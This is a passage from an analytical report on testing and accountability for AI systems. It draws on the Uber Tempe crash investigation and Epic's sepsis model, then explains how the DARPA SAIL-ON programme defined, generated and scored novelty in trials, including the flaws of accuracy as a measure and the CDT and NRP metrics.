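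*AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes how engineers usually design safety-critical systems. They define the task and operating conditions, list the known hazards, put a margin of safety around each and optimise the system within those margins. This makes the system robust to the listed hazards. But optimising for cost or weight tends to push a design close to the limits of what works, where a small change in conditions can cause a failure that nobody listed. Dietterich calls such systems "robust yet fragile".

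The record of earlier use can also hide warnings. In one of his examples, a car must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps out of the way, so the car records that it kept its distance. The car would have broken the rule if the pedestrian had stood still.

In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the driving software was not designed to allow for jaywalkers. The software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept recognising that person as a pedestrian,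 and it never recognised this woman as one.

Uber knew that people jaywalk. It used motorised dummies to train the operators in its cars to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on public roads. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and none of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode involved a car hitting a pedestrian. This record is weaker evidence of safety than it may have seemed. If every trip carried the same independent risk, 50,000 trips without such a collision would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with one every 17,000 trips or so (a rate of 3/50,000). The record also covered the software together with a person who could take over, so it could not show how safe the software was alone.

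Before the Tempe crash, the company knew that people jaywalk, but its software did not account for it. An ordinary fixed test with someone crossing mid-block could have exposed the gap, so the crash does not prove that developers need tests with unforeseen novelties. Those tests matter more for hazards that nobody at the developer has thought of. An investigator can hardly ask why the developer left such a hazard off its list, but can ask whether the developer looked for unknown hazards and followed up on anomalies.

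### Tracing a failure to a party

To trace a failure, an investigator needs to know which version of the system was running, what input it received, what it and the people around it did, and who made the decisions behind those actions. A score summarises many cases, so the investigator cannot use it to explain any one of them.

In the Tempe case, the NTSB could reconstruct events because Uber supplied the car's detailed logs. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. Over the next four seconds, the software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for a second because Uber had designed it to do so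 to address concerns about false alarms. By the end of that second, the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown.

The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up about a second before the impact. The agency also cited Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes. The company had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the video, and about five months before the crash it had reduced the crew from two people to one. The other contributing causes were the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. A test of the driving software, however thorough, would have missed most of these causes.

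Even this investigation provided only part of what accountability requires, because other bodies have to impose the consequences. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

Responsibility is harder to trace when a hospital configures a vendor's model. Suppose the sepsis model gives no warning about a patient who then dies. Epic may have built a poor model, the hospital may have set the threshold too high or tuned the model on unsuitable records, or the laboratory may have been slow with the blood count. In another case, the alarm may go off and a nurse may dismiss it as another false one. Any of these could happen with a model that has an AUC of 0.82.

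### Correction

After a failure, outsiders need evidence that the fix prevents a recurrence, causes no new failures, and reaches every copy in use. Tests that don't change are most useful at this stage, because anyone with access can run the old and new versions of the system on the same cases.

Uber changed its software to allow for the possibility that a pedestrian might jaywalk, and to remember an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new version recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Volvo, which made the car, ran its own simulation of the factory-fitted emergency braking that Uber had switched off during autonomous driving. The system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's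 simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Both companies were also replaying a known accident, so their results are some evidence that the fault was repaired but little evidence about future faults.

Many of Uber's other corrections concerned people. The company put a second operator back in the car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and created a safety department. These changes would not have affected any score for the software, so investigators had to check them by examining the company.

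A successful fix can also fail to reach users. By August 2025, more than four years after the Michigan study, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of Epic's model, but Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Insufficient, or a hindrance?

Critics of narrow benchmarks make two claims that need different evidence. One is that such benchmarks are insufficient for accountability. Both cases strongly support this claim, because the most important questions were about local patients, alarm thresholds, staffing and the sequence of events in a single failure. But the claim is modest, because no single test could have answered all those questions, and the NTSB would still have had to investigate even if there had been a better benchmark.

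The stronger claim is that narrow benchmarks make accountability worse than it would be without them, since a good score might give false assurance and discourage further checks. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them internally. This fits the claim but doesn't establish the cause, because hospitals may simply lack the staff or data to run a validation. The NTSB also cites research showing that people become worse at noticing an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer. A long run of good performance can therefore weaken human oversight of a system, though this research concerns people's experience of automation, not their response to published scores.

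Developers can also report selectively, choosing the definition, data or measure that makes their product look better. Epic's use of billing codes affected its first results, but that alone does not show that Epic meant to mislead. Its figures for the second version held up under outside testing but left out the alarm burden. Over a 12-hour horizon, staff at the four sites would have had to evaluate between 21 and 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis, which a reader could not have learned from the AUC alone.

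Benchmarks may also draw effort away from other tests. The survey by Hutchinson and colleagues is consistent with this, since researchers overwhelmingly tested on familiar data and rarely contributed new datasets for existing tasks. Hutchinson and colleagues suspect that conference reviewers reward new models, tasks and measures instead. But a count of published tests cannot show whether, without benchmarks, researchers would have run better tests or fewer tests of any kind.

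It is therefore plausible that a narrow score hinders accountability, but this is much less well established than the claim that it is insufficient for accountability. Whether it hinders also depends on how people use it. A hospital is better off having an AUC if it takes the score as a reason to run a local trial, but may be worse off if it uses the score in place of the trial.

### When the system changes after the test

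All of this assumes that the tested version is the one in use. Suppose the X-ray reader learns from radiologists' corrections. It passes a test in January and has changed hundreds of times by June, when it misses a case of tuberculosis. The January score describes a version that is no longer in use. To explain the failure, an investigator would need a copy of the June version and a record of the corrections it learned from. If two hospitals use the software, their copies will differ, so a test of one may not apply to the other. Responsibility also becomes harder to divide, because the vendor designed the learning procedure and the hospital's staff made the corrections.

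Epic's model already shows a mild form of this problem. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version had fixed coefficients, while hospitals train the second locally. All four sites in the 2026 study had tuned the second version before using it, so the researchers could not assess how well it works without tuning.

Using a system can also distort the data used to judge it. The 2026 study counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order them, making the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case and the alarm as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed noticeably after the new model came into use, which makes a large distortion less likely. They add that this kind of drift has no standard solution.

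The EU's AI Act deals with systems that change by having providers plan the changes. Article 3 defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, a high-risk system must undergo a new assessment after such a change. If the system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified and documented at the initial assessment do not count as substantial. Article 15 requires developers to limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later learning, and Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Under Article 25, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations.

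The Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called the predetermined change control plan. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer should describe the planned modifications, set out how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each, though significant changes outside the plan generally need one.

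Both arrangements suit changes that a developer can describe beforehand, such as retraining on images from a new scanner. They suit open-world learning less well, because the system adapts to something that nobody listed. A provider could still specify the learning procedure and a minimum level of performance after each update. But it would have to test that minimum on cases chosen before the novelty appeared, which may not show whether the system has learned correctly from it. The provider would therefore rely heavily on monitoring after release to find out.

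### The case for tests that outsiders can repeat

A defender of fixed benchmarks can object that accountability depends on outsiders being able to check a developer's claims, and that if nobody can repeat a test, they have to take the developer's word. The sepsis case supports this. Epic had given a figure for its model, so the Michigan researchers could compare it with their own and show that the model fell short. The first version used the same coefficients everywhere, so their result was also a warning to other hospitals. Tests that rely on secret novelties or on a single long task are less open to this kind of checking.

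The 2026 study that checked Epic's claims applied the same definition of sepsis and the same sensitivity target to each health system's own patients, rather than rerunning a fixed set of cases. Sites did not share patient data. Others can repeat the procedure, and the results remain relevant to the hospital where it is used. But it costs far more than running a public benchmark and requires access to medical records that most outsiders don't have.

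Some checks do not require a repeatable test. The operator in Tempe told investigators she had been attending to the car's control tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no interaction at that time, and records from the streaming service showed a programme had been playing on her phone throughout the trip. Nobody could rerun the crash, but the NTSB could check her account against records she did not control.

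## How novelty is defined, classified and generated for a test

A fixed test can show whether a self-driving car brakes for someone crossing mid-block, but only if the test's designers thought to include that case. It is harder to test how a system copes with something its developers never thought of, because someone has to think of it to write the test. Test designers usually handle this by defining novelty relative to the agent and its developers. The change must be unexpected to both, but the tester may know it in every detail.

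### Novel to whom?

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, give this idea a mathematical form. They distinguish the state of the world, w, from the observation that reaches the agent, x = P(w), where P stands for the sensors and any processing outside the agent. The agent uses x to update its internal state and choose an action. They also define a record E of every world state the agent has encountered, whether or not the agent remembers it. A new state w′ is a world novelty if

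min { D(w, w′) : w ∈ E } > δ,

which means that it differs from even the most similar state in the record by more than a threshold δ. An observation novelty meets the same condition, but with a measure and threshold that apply to what the agent can observe. Agent novelty involves no distance. It occurs when the agent cannot match an observation to any state it knows, or assigns it to a state reserved for new things.

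A change can be novel in one of these senses but not another. Boult and colleagues' main example is CartPole, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The world state includes gravity, the pole's length and the strength of each push, but the agent observes only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

| Change | New in the world? | New in what the agent observes? | Effect on performance |
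|---|---|---|---|
| A second cart appears that the agent cannot see and that never affects the first | Yes | No | None |
| A transmission glitch corrupts the image of a familiar scene | No | Yes | Depends on how the agent reacts |
| Gravity changes moderately | Yes | Yes | None for a near-optimal agent |
| A steady sideways force acts on the cart | Yes | Yes | Performance falls as the force grows |

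Whether any of these is also an agent novelty depends on the agent. The X-ray reader with three labels never registers agent novelty, because it gives every new disease one of those labels. If the disease looks different from the known ones, a better system could have caught it, but if it looks exactly like pneumonia, no system could detect it from the image alone. An investigator would want to know which was the case before blaming the developer.

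The definitions depend on the measure D, and an obvious choice works badly. Suppose a tester lists the physical constants of two CartPole worlds and takes the ordinary distance between the lists. Doubling gravity changes one number by 9.8, and doubling the length of the pole changes another by 1. If the tester records length in centimetres, the second change becomes 100 and looks much larger than the first. Boult and colleagues instead compare what happens next in the two worlds. They take an agent that is optimal in the old world, run it in the new one, and at each step compare the next observation with the one the old world would have produced. In simplified notation,

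D(old, new) = average over t of ‖next_old(xₜ, aₜ) − next_new(xₜ, aₜ)‖²,

where xₜ is the observation at step t and aₜ is the action the agent takes. The result is the average squared error of the agent's predictions when its model of the world is out of date.

A large prediction error doesn't necessarily hurt performance. Boult and colleagues tested a near-optimal pole-balancing agent that simulates a push in each direction and picks the better one. When the agent had the wrong value for gravity, its predictions were off but it balanced the pole just as well, presumably because the better direction to push stayed the same. Performance fell under a sideways force, which does change the better direction.

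They therefore measure harm separately, as regret, which is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best possible action in the same world. Regret is zero when a change is harmless and also when no action could help. For example, if the sideways force exceeds the strength of the agent's pushes, the pole falls whatever the agent does. Only changes between these extremes can test accommodation. Holder and colleagues' definition requires a loss of performance, so they would not count the gravity change as novelty for this agent.

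The record E covers what the agent has experienced, not what its designers expected. A designer could write code to handle stronger gravity without ever running the agent under it. Under the formula, stronger gravity would then be a world novelty even though the designer had foreseen it. SAIL-ON's definition addresses this by including the designers' assumptions, but a tester cannot read those from a log. The programme used a firewall between testers and designers as a practical substitute.

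### Eight types of novelty

These definitions help a tester judge whether a change is novel, but they don't help the tester decide which changes to include. SAIL-ON's teams listed eight types of novelty, which they called the novelty hierarchy. Holder and colleagues illustrate the final version with changes to chess.

| Group | Type | What changes | Chess example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entities | Objects | Things without goals of their own | The board gains extra columns |
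| | Agents | Other actors with goals | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| | Actions | What other agents do | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Multiple entities | Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| | Interactions | Behaviour that affects several things | Capturing an opponent's piece also removes the agent's piece |
| Complex phenomena | Environment | Conditions independent of any one thing | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
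| | Goals | What other agents are trying to achieve | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
| | Events | Changes that no agent directly chooses | Captured pieces return after a delay |

The teams revised the list several times. The version in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) has "rules" in place of "environment". A shared list makes it easier to cover many kinds of change. For example, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) used the list in *NovPhy*, a test of physical reasoning, to choose eight novelties that cover all the types.

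The boundaries between the types are less clear than the table suggests. Adding columns to a chessboard counts as a change to an object, but it affects every piece and could also be classified as a change to the environment. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) report in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* that the groups that generated novelties applied the type descriptions by different standards. They also note that the name "hierarchy" is historical and implies no ranking, though the later types may require more sophisticated models of the world.

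### Novelty as a change to the environment

Molineaux and colleagues tried to remove the ambiguity with a formal language for describing simulated worlds. Each description contains a set of rules and a scenario generator. The rules include what each action does and what happens without anyone acting. The scenario generator specifies the starting conditions and how performance is scored. A novelty is a sequence of edits to either part. Molineaux and colleagues defined 30 edits to the rules, such as adding an action or removing one of its preconditions, and a smaller set for the scenario generator.

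One CartPole example is a "gravitational jump". The tester adds a clock, a process that advances it, and an event that tilts every pole and resets the clock when it passes 20, so the poles lurch at regular intervals. Under a formal test, this counts as an environment novelty because the clock triggers the event and agents can't affect the clock. In another example, a moving gravitational anomaly pulls on nearby carts only if they are in motion. This is an event novelty because agents can influence that condition by pushing a cart. The language has a test of this kind for each of the eight types.

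This approach treats novelty as the difference between two environments, regardless of what any agent has experienced. Molineaux and colleagues argue that if novelty is instead relative to experience, two agents face the "same" novelty only when their experience is identical. A hospital comparing two vendors' products would want both to face the same change, whatever their training. But it would also want to know whether either product had already been trained on that change, which can't be determined from a description of the environment alone. The two accounts are therefore complementary, since the environment-based one specifies the test and the experience-based one establishes whether it tested novelty for a particular system.

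Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge that the formal language has limits. Some ambiguity remains, because the same change can fall under a different type if someone describes the original environment differently. The language also cannot describe a change in what an agent observes, such as a robot losing its GPS signal. Boult and colleagues' framework can describe such a change through the function P.

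### The Monopoly generator

GNOME, one of several novelty generators used in SAIL-ON, is a Monopoly simulator that Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) describe in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*. Four players roll two dice, move around a board of 40 spaces, buy properties and charge each other rent. A player who owns every property of one colour has a monopoly and may build houses and hotels there, which raise the rent steeply. The last player who is not bankrupt wins.

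A tester first chooses what to alter. GNOME can change the colours, prices and rents of properties, the order and length of the spaces, the number of dice and the odds of each throw. It can also add things the ordinary game doesn't have, such as a new kind of building. It supports hundreds of novelties and can combine them.

In Monopoly, a small change to the board can greatly affect strategy. Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties, are normally the only blue ones, so a player needs both before building on either. If the tester turns Boardwalk lime green, each property becomes its own colour group, and whoever buys one can build there immediately. If the tester turns both lime green, the board looks just as different but the strategy stays the same. Under Boult and colleagues' definitions, a competent player would have no regret in the second case.

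Other alterations, such as adding a third die, work less directly. A player on Park Place has a 1 in 36 chance of throwing the two needed to reach Boardwalk with two dice, but no chance with three, because the lowest throw is then three. More generally, extra dice make a player less likely to land on two properties of the same colour in succession. Monopolies then earn less, while owning all four railroads still pays well. An agent has to work this out from play or from its own model of the game.

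The tester also has to check that the change affects play. *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023) describes one way to do this, using an agent with no special means of handling novelty. The researchers first measured the agent's win rate in the ordinary game over 20 sets of 10,000 games. They counted a novelty as viable if it raised or lowered that rate enough.

Monopoly involves a lot of luck, so it helps to test a novelty over many games. If four evenly matched players each win a quarter of their games, chance typically moves a player's win rate by about 0.4 percentage points over 10,000 games, but by about 8 points over 31. A tester can therefore confirm an effect that an agent would struggle to notice from its own results. But a novelty that shifts the win rate doesn't always make a workable test. Kejriwal and Thomas made every property green except Boardwalk and Park Place. When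 different players bought those two, neither would usually sell, and since each player also collected $200 per lap, the game tended to go on forever.

GNOME runs a series of games and, from some point on, applies the alteration at the start of each one. In one 40-game example, the first nine games are normal and the other 31 are altered. The alteration can vary within fixed limits, for instance with a random choice of three, four or five dice in each altered game. The three opponents are scripted players that follow established strategies and do not adapt.

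The agent gets no signal from the simulator that anything has changed. It may use its existing model of the game and whatever it can publicly observe during play, including the other players' moves. Its developers can practise with the simulator, the scripted opponents and a public example generator, but they do not have the evaluation generator, which had about 45 to 50 novelties. The testers periodically released a few of these to help the developers improve, then used the unreleased ones in the next evaluation.

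A new colour may appear in the game's data as an unfamiliar word, and a program could treat any such word as a sign of novelty without understanding how the change affects play. Kejriwal and Thomas trusted developers not to exploit such clues. A program can also crash on the unfamiliar word and so fail for reasons unrelated to strategy. The testers tried to prevent this with a trial period before each formal evaluation.

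### Recovery and improvement

An agent that notices that Boardwalk has turned lime green may win more often than it did before the change. *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* (Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, 2024) sets a more general goal. It distinguishes weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning, and argues that a fully developed system should be antifragile, meaning that it not only withstands adverse events, as a robust system does, but also adapts to them quickly and becomes better at handling them. The paper's example is the immune system.

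Antifragility is harder to test than recovery. Suppose two agents each need 20 games to recover after the tester adds a die. When the tester later changes the rents, the first agent needs 20 games again, but the second needs ten. Only the second agent has become better at handling change, and a trial with one novelty would score them equally. Even with two novelties, the tester would need to know that the rent change was not easier to recover from than the extra die.

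### Why difficulty cannot be fixed in advance

SAIL-ON's teams added grades of easy, medium and hard to the eight types. Doctor and colleagues say the grades refer to both detecting a novelty and accommodating it. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, a longer paper by Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023), mentions only accommodation.

The distinction matters because a change can be easy to detect but hard to handle, or the reverse. A new colour on the board is visible at once, but a die that shows six a quarter of the time instead of a sixth must be thrown about 80 times before the expected number of sixes is two standard deviations above the average for a fair die.

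Both papers separate the complexity of a domain from the difficulty of a novelty within it. Complexity describes the space of possibilities, such as how many states a game has and how many routes lead to a win, while difficulty is the challenge a particular change presents. If complexity predicted difficulty, testers could rate a novelty's difficulty before any agent had faced it. Doctor and colleagues propose measures of a domain's size, how rare its successful strategies are, and how varied it is, but they leave open whether tasks in more complex domains are always harder or only harder on average.

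Their own examples show that a more complex environment does not necessarily make a task harder. A city street is far more complex than a chessboard, yet driving forward one yard is easier than beating a strong chess player. Adding a boulder to a maze makes the environment more complex but can make the task easier by blocking a wrong turn.

Difficulty also depends on the agent. A large rock barely matters to a bulldozer but stops a robot vacuum cleaner. In the earlier paper, Doctor and colleagues trained neural networks on CartPole under one level of gravity and tested them under another. Good performance required networks with more layers, especially when gravity increased. Boult and colleagues' agent, which simulated each push, handled a range of gravity values without adaptation. A tester would therefore rate an increase in gravity as harder after watching the networks than after watching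 the simulating agent.

Testers could run several agents on each novelty and grade its difficulty by their results, but the grades would depend on which agents they chose. Holder and colleagues conclude from SAIL-ON that there is no clear way to measure a task's difficulty beforehand. A vendor's claim that its product "handles medium novelties" would therefore mean little unless the vendor said which agents were used to grade them.

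### Is a listed novelty still open-world?

Boult and colleagues argue that any defined set of worlds, together with a list of possible transformations between them, is by definition a closed world. Their framework avoids this by defining how to check whether something is novel instead of how to produce it. Holder and colleagues also concede that "true open-world tasks are those we have not yet considered", even in simulation.

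SAIL-ON somewhat strengthens this objection. In its final phase, agents also had to classify novelties by the hierarchy, in a language agreed with the testers, so the agents' designers knew all eight types and could prepare a response to each.

A change can arguably still be novel when its type is known in advance. A designer who expects "a new attribute of an object" still does not know that Boardwalk will turn green, or what a player should do about it. There are also too many possible changes to prepare for each one. Monopoly has 22 coloured properties in eight colours, which allows 8²², or about 7 × 10¹⁹, ways of colouring the board. With Molineaux and colleagues' language, a program could even generate novelties at random, so nobody would have thought of the particular change beforehand.

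The number of possibilities is the weaker part of this argument. Chess has more positions than anyone could list, yet it is a standard example of a closed world because its rules stay fixed. A programmer who expects recolouring can also write one routine that reads the colour groups before each game and handles every colouring. The green Boardwalk therefore tests open-world learning only if the agent's designers assumed that colours never change, because the agent then has to cope with a broken assumption. Otherwise, the test shows only that their routine works.

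Results from a novelty hierarchy that developers already know can be evidence that an agent copes with unannounced changes of those types. They are much weaker evidence that it copes with unforeseen changes in general, and they become weaker as developers see more examples. Testers could get closer to the general case by keeping a whole type of novelty secret, not just its instances. In either case, outsiders would need a record of what the developers knew before the test to judge the result.

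## How the SAIL-ON programme ran and scored its trials

In March 2019 DARPA invited researchers to build AI systems that could cope with novel situations, which it considered typical of military operations. The invitation, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), set three goals: develop principles for describing and measuring novelty, create agents that act effectively when they meet novelty, and test those agents in several domains, one of them military. In ASDNews' *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), Ted Senator, the programme's manager, said an agent must first detect novelty, then characterise it, accommodate it and update its model of the world.

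DARPA split the work between evaluation teams, which built the test environments and novelty generators, and agent teams, which built the systems under test. A government team was to check the agents independently and run a final military trial. Holder and colleagues report that DARPA selected six evaluation teams and ten agent teams. DARPA planned three phases, the first lasting 18 months and the other two 12 months each.

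DARPA asked each evaluation team to propose a domain in which a capable AI program already existed, so that its normal performance could serve as a baseline. In five of the resulting domains, an agent acts and sees what happens next. These interactive domains were Angry Birds (a puzzle game in which the player launches birds at pigs), CartPole, Minecraft, Monopoly and ViZDoom (a research platform based on the shooting game Doom). In the perceptual domains, which included image and activity recognition, an agent only labels what it receives.

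*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a scenario from the military simulation. The agent controls a fighter jet that has to destroy an ammunition store while evading two missile launchers. The missiles' range is fixed in the ordinary version, but the evaluators can extend it, and an agent that fails to notice keeps sending aircraft to be shot down. This novelty had easy, medium and hard versions, with ranges of 50, 55 and 60 km.

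The first phase tested agents only on changes to objects. The second added changes to other agents, their actions, and the relations and interactions between things, and the third added changes to the environment, goals and events. Each of the three main evaluations also added more domains. By the end, every agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in three domains and in the military simulation.

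### Keeping testers and designers apart

DARPA complained in its invitation that researchers were testing their agents on novelties they had invented themselves. A team that invents the novelty can prepare its agent for it, as a programmer could for the recoloured Monopoly board. Holder and colleagues add that such experiments often lead to over-engineered systems that fail in the real world.

SAIL-ON used a firewall to keep the evaluators' novelties from the agent teams. It also required work in several domains, which made narrow preparation less useful, since a routine for reading property colours doesn't help in Angry Birds. For the vision tests, DARPA SAIL-ON's *Welcome to Sail-On Client’s documentation!* describes a program that connects each algorithm to a separate evaluation server.

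The separation was incomplete, however. DARPA required both kinds of team to share results and revise the list of novelty types together, so agent designers helped write the categories evaluators would test them on. DARPA had also said it preferred generators with unpredictable output to ones that chose from a long list of prepared situations. The Monopoly evaluators' library was closer to such a list, although they drew some details at random.

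Secrecy also makes the results hard to verify. Holder and colleagues acknowledge this problem for peer reviewers but consider the separation essential. If a paper reports that an agent recovered from a hard novelty in Monopoly, a reviewer who doesn't have the novelty cannot rerun the trial, check that the change affected play, or find out whether it resembled one the evaluators had already released. The reviewer can check the method, because the simulator, scripted opponents and metric definitions are public, but has to trust the evaluators for the result.

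Trusting the evaluator is still better than trusting the developer, because the evaluator has much less to gain from an agent's success. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), for example, reports that an independent evaluator with separate DARPA funding tested the team's Monopoly player. But evaluators make mistakes too, and outsiders can't check a hidden novelty for faults as they could check the public tasks in SWE-bench, where they found some. Evaluators could publish their novelties after the trials, but developers could then prepare later agents for them.

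### What happens in a trial

*Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* (Pinto, Renz and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure that works in any domain. A trial is a sequence of instances, such as games, puzzle levels or images.

Before the trial, the agent being tested and a baseline agent both train on ordinary instances. The baseline is a strong system with no means of handling novelty. Both then work through the same kind of sequence, attempting each instance once in a fixed order. The first instances are ordinary, but at some point the evaluators introduce a change that lasts until the end of the trial. The agent does not know when the change will come or how many instances will follow it.

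After every instance, the evaluators record the agent's task score and its estimate of the probability that the world has changed. The agent also reports a threshold, and an estimate above it counts as an alarm. In the Monopoly trials that Kejriwal and Thomas describe, the agent instead sends a yes-or-no signal once it is confident.

The evaluators then reset the agent to its initial state and start another trial with the change at a different point. A single trial shows little because luck affects both the scores and the alarms. Pinto and colleagues' demonstration with Angry Birds ran 50 trials for each of 18 novelties. Each trial had 10 to 20 ordinary levels followed by 100 altered ones, so the whole demonstration used roughly 100,000 levels.

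The baseline agent shows how much a change lowers the performance of a system that cannot adapt. Usually both the baseline and the novelty-handling agent do worse at first, and then a good novelty-handling agent recovers while the baseline does not. Some agents, which Holder and colleagues call robust, hardly get worse because their method does not depend on what changed. Angry Birds had no clear best player, so Pinto and colleagues used the average of three competition entrants as their baseline.

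An agent may fail to recover from a change because it did not notice it, or because it noticed but did not know what to do. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics*, which covers the perceptual domains, lists two test conditions called "System Detection" and "Given Detection". The names suggest that the agent has to find the change itself in the first condition and that the evaluators tell it about the change in the second. If it does well only when told, detection is the problem. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, running language-model agents on altered computer tasks with and without a description of the change.

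### Why ordinary accuracy fails

Pinto and colleagues rejected accuracy, precision and recall as measures of detection because all three ignore the order of the instances. These measures score each instance separately on whether the agent correctly judges that the world has changed. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of altered instances on which the agent raises an alarm.

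In a hypothetical trial with 10 ordinary games and 100 altered ones, one agent signals a change from the first game onward. Another signals no change until 50 altered games have passed, then signals one for the rest of the trial.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that always signals a change | 91% | 91% | 100% |
| Agent that detects the change after 50 altered games | 55% | 100% | 50% |

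The agent that always signals has a much higher accuracy, even though it has detected nothing. If the trial had 100 ordinary games and 10 altered ones, its accuracy would be 9%. The score therefore depends heavily on how long the evaluators make each part of the trial.

Pinto and colleagues found similar reversals in their own data. One agent had 16% accuracy on a novelty that it never correctly detected. Another had only 14% accuracy on a different novelty, although it correctly detected the change in 54% of trials and never raised a false alarm. In a third case, accuracy was 93% and precision 99%, but the agent raised an alarm too early in 16% of trials. Balanced accuracy, which gives ordinary and altered instances equal weight, also fails, because an agent that always raises an alarm and one that never does both get 50%. Precision is undefined in a trial where the agent raises no alarms,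 because it is calculated by dividing by the number of alarms.

### Scoring detection

SAIL-ON's detection metrics instead treat the whole trial as the unit.

| Metric | What it measures | Better |
|---|---|---|
| CDT (correctly detected trials) | Share of trials in which the agent raises an alarm after the change and none before it | Higher |
| FP (false positives) | Share of trials with at least one alarm before the change | Lower |
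| FN-CDT (false negatives in correctly detected trials) | Average number of altered instances that pass before the alarm, counting only correctly detected trials | Lower |

A false alarm spoils the whole trial, whether it comes one instance before the change or twenty. An agent therefore has to be very reliable on each instance. Suppose it has a 1% chance of a false alarm on each ordinary case, independently of the others. Over 50 ordinary cases, the chance of at least one is

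1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

The detector would raise a false alarm in 39% of trials before any novelty appeared, so its CDT could not exceed about 61%. To keep false alarms to 5% of trials, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per case.

Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but delays detection. Suppose 1% of ordinary cases and half of altered cases look suspicious to the agent. If it raises an alarm at the first suspicious case, an average of one altered case passes before it detects the change. If it waits for two suspicious cases in a row, it raises a false alarm in about 0.5% of trials, but an average of five altered cases pass. A hospital might accept that delay for an unfamiliar implant but not for a contagious disease, so the choice of rule depends on the application as well as the metrics.

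Pinto and colleagues describe their detection measures as independent of the number of ordinary instances. This is true of the formulas, but an agent's results may still depend on that number. The agent that raises an alarm at the first suspicious instance would spoil about 10% of trials with ten ordinary instances and 39% of trials with 50. Anyone comparing two published FP figures therefore needs to know how many ordinary instances each trial contained.

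FN-CDT can also mislead on its own, because it leaves out every trial in which the agent failed. An agent that detects only the most obvious change, in one trial out of 100, can have a perfect delay of zero. Pinto and colleagues generally prefer an agent that detects more changes slowly to one that detects few changes quickly. Gamage and colleagues define delay slightly differently. They include the task on which the agent detects the novelty, so immediate detection counts as one in their test and as zero in FN-CDT.

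A program could even score well on all three metrics just by counting levels. In the Angry Birds demonstration, every trial contained a change, which always came after 10 to 20 ordinary levels. A program that raised an alarm at level 21 in every trial would have a CDT of 100% and no false positives. If each starting point were equally likely, its average delay would be five levels. One of the tested agents, with the same CDT, needed more than eight levels to detect one novelty. There is no sign that any agent relied on counting levels, and the agents were not supposed to know the range. But developers might infer it from earlier trials, so it would help to vary the starting point more widely and include some trials with no change.

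### Scoring recovery

The other five metrics measure performance on the task. They use two formulas, one for novelty reaction performance (NRP) and one for performance task improvement (PTI):

NRP = agent's score after the change / baseline's score before it

PTI = agent's score after the change / (agent's score after + baseline's score after)

An NRP of 1 means the novelty-handling agent does as well in the altered world as the baseline did in the ordinary one. A PTI of 0.5 means the two agents do equally well after the change, and a higher value means the novelty-handling agent does better.

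Suppose the baseline scores 0.80 before the change and a constant 0.40 after it. The agent averages 0.60 over all the altered instances, with 0.35 in the first tenth and 0.76 in the last.

| Metric | Altered instances counted | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
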